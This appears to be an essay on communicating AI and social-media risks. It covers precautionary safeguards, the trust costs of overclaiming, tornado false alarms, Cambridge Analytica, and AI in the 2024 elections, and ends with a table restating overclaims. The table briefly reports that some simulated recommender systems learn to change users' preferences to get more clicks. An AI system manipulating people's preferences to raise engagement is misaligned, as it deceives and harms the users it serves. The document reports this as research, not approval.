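Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* proposes a different test for both feeds and chatbots. Regulators would ask whether a particular feature works through an identified route to harm, instead of whether a platform caused a disorder such as depression. Depression has many causes, so companies can always point to another one, and by the time a doctor diagnoses it, the damage may be months or years old. The proposed test would make evidence available earlier, but someone would still have to show that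 the route leads to harm. For example, autoplay may well make people watch for longer, but banning it would help them little if the extra viewing isn't very harmful.

### When is precaution worth its price?

Precaution means acting against a harm that nobody has yet established. The case for it is strongest when the harm would be severe and hard to undo, when much of it could happen before better evidence arrives, and when the safeguard imposes little burden and is likely to work. Safeguards against biological weapons meet these conditions fairly well. Nobody can undo an epidemic, but a company can loosen a filter within days if it blocks too many legitimate biologists. A company can't recall a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, once it has published them, so delaying publication keeps more options open.

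Precaution also has drawbacks. The Surgeon General's report cited a study as evidence that graphic content about self-harm can make the behavior seem normal. According to Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, the same study found that users often supported one another, suggested treatment and gave advice on stopping. A filter that removed every conversation about self-harm would remove that help too. Precaution against one danger takes money and attention away from other dangers, and a false alarm may make the public slower to believe the next warning.

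Reversibility matters because it limits the loss from a wrong decision. Suppose that half the cost of the 1.8-unit safeguard, and half the possible loss, fall in each of two years. At a probability of 0.29, imposing the safeguard on everyone for both years loses 0.34 units on average. Now suppose that the company instead tries it on a tenth of its users in the first year and learns from the trial whether the true probability is 0.20 or 0.43. The first year then loses about 0.02 units on average. In the second year, the company extends the safeguard to everyone if the probability is 0.43 and drops it if the probability is 0.20, for an average gain of 0.07 units. Over the two years, starting with a trial gains about 0.05 units on average.

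That result depends on the company dropping the safeguard. A legislature can repeal any law, but once a regulator has hired inspectors and companies have built businesses selling age checks, some people will have their own reasons to keep it. A rule that lapses after three years unless legislators renew it is more reversible than one that lasts until they repeal it. The evaluation also has to start before the rule takes effect, or legislators may have no baseline for judging the results when they decide whether to renew it.

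Some AI developers use if-then commitments, deciding in advance how they will respond to certain evidence. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a developer commits to strengthening security, restricting the model's release and monitoring its use in real time if the model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological or similar weapons. People who disagree about whether a model will ever reach that point can still agree on what should happen if it does. But so far developers have mostly written their own conditions, usually without numerical limits on risk, and one study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies kept some of them better than others.

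A company could similarly commit to removing a chatbot feature if a six-month trial finds that the feature raises the share of users with severe symptoms of dependence by one percentage point. The commitment needs a deadline for the trial and a rule that the company must remove the feature if it misses the deadline. Otherwise, the company could keep the feature by never running the trial.

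## Does overclaiming damage the credibility of AI risk arguments?

If an author wrongly claims that algorithms have radicalised millions of people, the public may trust the author less. Experts who study social media may discount everything else the author says, including the parts about AI, and opponents may use the claim to attack the whole argument. There is some evidence about each of these effects, though most of it comes from subjects other than AI.

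### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

People overclaim partly because they expect admitting doubt to make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read a statistic, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, others read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the combined effects in standard deviations, compared with people who saw only the estimate.

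| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A verbal caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range made people slightly less sure of the number, as it should, and hardly changed their trust in its source. The vague caveat reduced trust more. The researchers then tested a range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

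*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a wide range, from 10% to 34%, did not detectably lower trust in the source, while a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. In a second study, in Britain, which included forecasts of deaths, neither a range nor a verbal caveat lowered trust in the source.

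A writer can therefore report that switching on X's algorithm raised opposition to the Trump investigations by between 0.8 and 10.2 percentage points, and expect to lose very little trust. But many of the doubts about social media research can't be expressed as a numerical range, such as the doubt that arises because YouTube changed its algorithm before most of the research began. Kerr and colleagues call doubt about the underlying evidence "indirect" uncertainty, and their experiments didn't test it. The sources in these experiments were also mostly official or scientific, and readers may be less forgiving of a campaigner.

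### What happens after a mistake?

Even if advocates lose little by being honest, they may also lose little by exaggerating. The closest evidence comes from cases where people learned that earlier claims had been wrong.

In the 2010s, psychologists repeated many published experiments and often failed to get the same results. Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020), in *No Replication, no Trust?*, told some people that 39 of 100 studies had been successfully repeated and told others that 83% had. Those who read the lower figure trusted psychologists much less. Explaining the failures, describing reforms or even reporting that results had since become more reliable did not significantly restore trust.

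Individuals may recover credibility more easily than a whole profession. According to *No harm in being self-corrective*, researchers who criticise their own work and say they will do better gain credibility with the public. If the same is true of writers on AI, Vendrov probably lost little credibility by adding a note to his forum post that the evidence for harm was weak.

AI risk arguments are warnings, so research on weather warnings may be a better guide. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report that 74% of American tornado warnings over one five-year period were false alarms. They surveyed people soon after severe storms and found that 65% thought false alarms almost never happened in their area. Yet people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Their model predicts that if 70% of people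 in one county acted on a warning, about 66% would do so in a similar county with a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher.

Trainor and colleagues urge caution because several earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect. But Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

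Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, so an experiment is a better test of whether false alarms reduce trust. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. When 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, students rated their trust in the forecasts at 2.3 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.8 when 53% were. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice raised average trust from 2.5 to 2.7 and made students more likely to follow it. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* also reports that people trusted warnings more when probabilities were included.

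Everyone in a town can see when a tornado warning was a false alarm, but most people who hear an overclaim about social media and radicalisation may never learn that it was wrong, because the evidence against it appears slowly, in journal articles that few people read. Experts and opponents are more likely to notice.

### Do experts dismiss the whole argument?

Misinformation researchers have already argued about exaggerated claims in their field. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) describe three common misperceptions: that the average person sees a lot of false or inflammatory content, that algorithms are largely responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarisation. They blame public intellectuals and journalists for sweeping claims that don't fit much of the evidence. One of them, David Rothschild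 of Microsoft Research, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

In *Misinformation on Misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023) had made a similar complaint about alarmist stories. They list six misconceptions, including that falsehoods spread faster than the truth and that people believe whatever they see online. They call misinformation's influence on behaviour "overblown", because misinformation often reaches people who already agree with it.

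Budak and colleagues rejected the claim about the average user but kept a narrower one about the small minority who consume the most false and extreme content. They want platforms held responsible for what they show that minority, and they want more access to data.

There is some evidence that doubts about the harms of social media carry over to AI. In 2023 Altay, Felix Simon and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown too. They reasoned that there is already more false content than people want, so making it easier to produce would change little. But their argument applies a finding about demand to a new technology, and doesn't show that they had stopped listening to people who exaggerate.

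Shah's refusal to defer to researchers who may have been drawn into the field by bad arguments comes closer to showing that overclaiming damages credibility. This is one person's reaction, but it is reasonable, and a simple calculation shows how much less weight those researchers' views might deserve.

Suppose a reader thinks that 60% of authors are careful and 40% are careless. Careful authors get 90% of their claims right and careless ones get 50% right. Before checking anything, the reader should expect a claim to be right 74% of the time. The reader then checks one claim and finds that it is wrong. The chance that the author is careful falls from 60% to 23%:

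(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.23

The reader should now give the author's next claim only a 59% chance of being right. That is a large drop for one mistake, but it matters only where the reader has to take the author's word for something. An expert who can check Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof has no reason to trust it less because of what their introduction says about polarisation. Forecasts of how soon AI will become dangerous rely much more on the author's judgement, so the same mistake gives readers more reason to doubt them.

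Experts also disagree about how harmful misinformation is, so an author can't please them all. In *Misinformation is a threat to society* (2024), van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky reply that misinformation has clear and measurable effects and that playing these down is itself risky. Van der Linden helped run the experiments on uncertainty and trust. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate in which a commentary in *Nature* called misinformation an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Calling the harm a myth would be overclaiming too.

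### What do opponents do with an overclaim?

Harris and Raskin's talk *The AI Dilemma* gave critics an obvious target by presenting social media as humanity's first contest with AI, which humanity lost. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the talk treats AI in the same misleading way that the earlier film, *The Social Dilemma*, treated social media. She says the film depicted social media as having godlike power over its users, portrayed algorithms as angry men in a control room, and stated as fact that they caused harms on which the research was inconclusive. She calls the talk "Panic-as-a-Business".

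The complaint about causation is fair, since Harris and Raskin named no studies for the harms they listed. But it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI, and Weiss-Blatt needs other arguments for that. Her main one concerns the talk's claim that half of more than 700 researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. She found that only 162 of the 738 respondents had answered the question about losing control of AI, and cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that only 81 people gave 10% or more. The question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which Harris shortened on Twitter to "EVERYONE DIES".

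Harris and Raskin misdescribed the survey. The small number of answers is a less serious problem than Weiss-Blatt suggests, because the organisers put the question to only some of the respondents. With 162 answers, a result of half has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The 17% response rate is a more serious problem, since researchers who worry about AI may have been keener to take part. A later survey of 2,778 researchers by the same group, AI Impacts, had a similar result, with between 38% and 51% giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

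AI Impacts had already published good advice on this. Its *Paper Summary* of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues said that expressing uncertainty in numbers "is fine".

Weiss-Blatt also argues that sensational warnings distract people from real problems such as deepfakes and bias. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They report that reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but did not make them less worried about present ones.

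Opponents of regulation use overclaims in the same way. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* opens by noting that the World Economic Forum had ranked AI-powered misinformation as the most severe threat of the next two years, ahead of war and extreme weather. The ranking helps Cato present the whole subject as a panic and recommend free expression as the remedy.

Careful wording may not protect against determined opponents, though, because it is unlikely to satisfy those who object to the research itself. *Misinformed about misinformation* describes American research institutions that closed after lawsuits over their work on misinformation, and governments that have used misinformation laws against journalists.

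*The AI Dilemma* also found a large audience despite the criticism, and its exaggerations may have helped. We don't know how many viewers later came to distrust the speakers. The experiments on statistics, psychology and weather didn't cover people who warn of AI risk, so applying their results to AI is an argument by analogy, much like applying research on feeds to chatbots. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show people the talk either as Harris and Raskin gave it or with its social media claims restated, then tell half of each group what the studies had found. A week later, they could ask everyone how much they trusted the speakers and whether they supported safety testing.

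### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that it had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to this. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, had boasted that it held thousands of pieces of information on every American adult and used them to match advertisements to voters' personalities. Christopher Wylie, the former employee who exposed the company, said it had targeted people's "inner demons". Many people concluded that it had swung the American election and the Brexit referendum.

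Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated Cambridge Analytica for more than three years. In 2020 it reported that the company had not been involved in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. It also found that the company's methods were mostly well known and used widely available technology, and that some of its staff had doubted their accuracy.

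In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues published the best evidence for targeting by personality, an experiment with cosmetics advertisements on Facebook. People were about 50% more likely to buy when the advertisement matched their personality. But the campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to only 390 purchases. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, matching brought in roughly 80 extra sales. Other researchers objected that Facebook's software may have shown the matched and mismatched advertisements to different kinds of people, which would make the comparison unreliable.

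Changing votes is harder than selling make-up. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. However, in 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues found that matching messages to people's personal characteristics could make the messages more persuasive on one policy issue, though they found no further gain from using more than one characteristic.

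Critics of Cambridge Analytica treated the company's sales pitch as evidence. Weiss-Blatt calls this kind of criticism "criti-hype", which repeats a company's exaggerations while condemning them. Writers on AI risk can do the same when they take an AI lab's boasts about its product at face value.

The privacy complaint was still sound. It led Facebook to agree in 2019 to pay the US Federal Trade Commission a $5 billion penalty over its handling of users' data, and the regulators didn't need to show that anyone's vote had changed.

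### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum warned that false information could undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments, in a year when about half the world's adults could vote. Harris and Raskin had gone further and called 2024 "the last human election". Taken literally, that is a forecast about later elections, so the 2024 results can't refute it.

Some of what people feared from AI in the 2024 elections did happen. Two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Biden won the primary anyway. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said that AI content made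 up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections, though the company had an interest in reporting a low figure. The Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated content had measurably changed the result of the American election, but said there was little data on its effects.

One election did go badly wrong. In December Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner. The court mentioned AI, but the intelligence was mainly about networks of accounts and paid influencers, which monitoring for deepfakes would not have detected.

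The forecast that generative AI would disrupt the 2024 elections was therefore mostly wrong, perhaps partly because people took it seriously and took precautions. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election. Most of those requests were probably harmless, and anyone determined could have used another program, so the refusals can't explain much of the lack of disruption. The 2024 result is also weak evidence about later elections, since AI can now out-argue champion debaters.

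### Past false alarms and the cost of understatement

People who doubt AI risk often point to earlier panics, such as the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Those who worry can answer with tobacco and leaded petrol, where the warnings were right and governments were slow to act. Neither list is strong evidence, because each side picked its own examples. To learn anything from history, someone would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out and count the ones that came true. Even then, some warnings would look like false alarms because people acted on them in time. Programmers spent years fixing the date problem before 2000, and their work is one reason so little went wrong.

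An earlier false alarm is better evidence against a new warning when the same people raised both for the same reasons. If Harris was too sure about social media, we should check his claims about AI more closely, but that gives us no reason to doubt a researcher whose arguments have never relied on claims about social media.

Saying too little can also do serious damage. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. From 1966 American cigarette packets warned only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", which was weaker than the evidence supported, and Congress did not require stronger wording until 1970. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* notes that the failure to warn people before the volcanic eruptions of Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 brought lasting criticism, whereas people later judged one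 large evacuation in the 1970s to have been justified even though no eruption followed.

More trusted advice is also not always better advice. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, the best policy was to salt the roads whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. People gave the highest trust ratings when the computer recommended salting only at 40% or more. That version raised the fewest false alarms, but anyone who followed it exactly would have finished with nothing, compared with $15,000 for following the 20% rule. A writer who cares only about being trusted can make the same mistake by leaving out every unlikely but severe risk.

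### Restating the claims

The sentences on the left are typical overclaims, not quotations. Those on the right are as strong as the evidence allows.

| Overclaim | Restatement |
|---|---|
| Algorithms have shut us all in echo chambers. | American Facebook users see much more from their own political side than from the other, but feed ranking seems to add little to the effect of their own friends and clicks. |
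| YouTube turns ordinary viewers into extremists. | In 2020 most views of extremist videos on YouTube came from people who already subscribed to such channels, and nobody can now properly test the algorithm YouTube used before 2019. |
| Social media algorithms are tearing society apart. | Seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed in 2023 moved some users' political attitudes slightly to the right, without detectably changing how they felt about the other party. |
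| Social media is as addictive as a drug. | Many people use social media more than they want to, but few adults in an American survey of Instagram users had symptoms that suggested addiction. |
| Social media caused the teenage mental health crisis. | Adults who leave Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks feel slightly better on average, and researchers still disagree about how much social media contributed to the rise in teenage depression. |
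| Recommendation algorithms have learned to manipulate billions of people. | Some simulated recommenders learn to change their users' preferences to get more clicks, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether real ones do. |
| Social media was a rogue AI, and humanity lost. | Companies chose to rank posts by engagement, and on Twitter this showed people political posts that they said they didn't want. |
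| Chatbots will secretly reprogram what we believe. | AI can change people's opinions in an open conversation, though most of the effect fades within a year, and eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot had little effect. |
| Half of AI researchers think AI will probably kill everyone. | In a survey that 17% of the researchers contacted answered, about half of the 162 who were asked saw at least a 10% chance that losing control of AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. |
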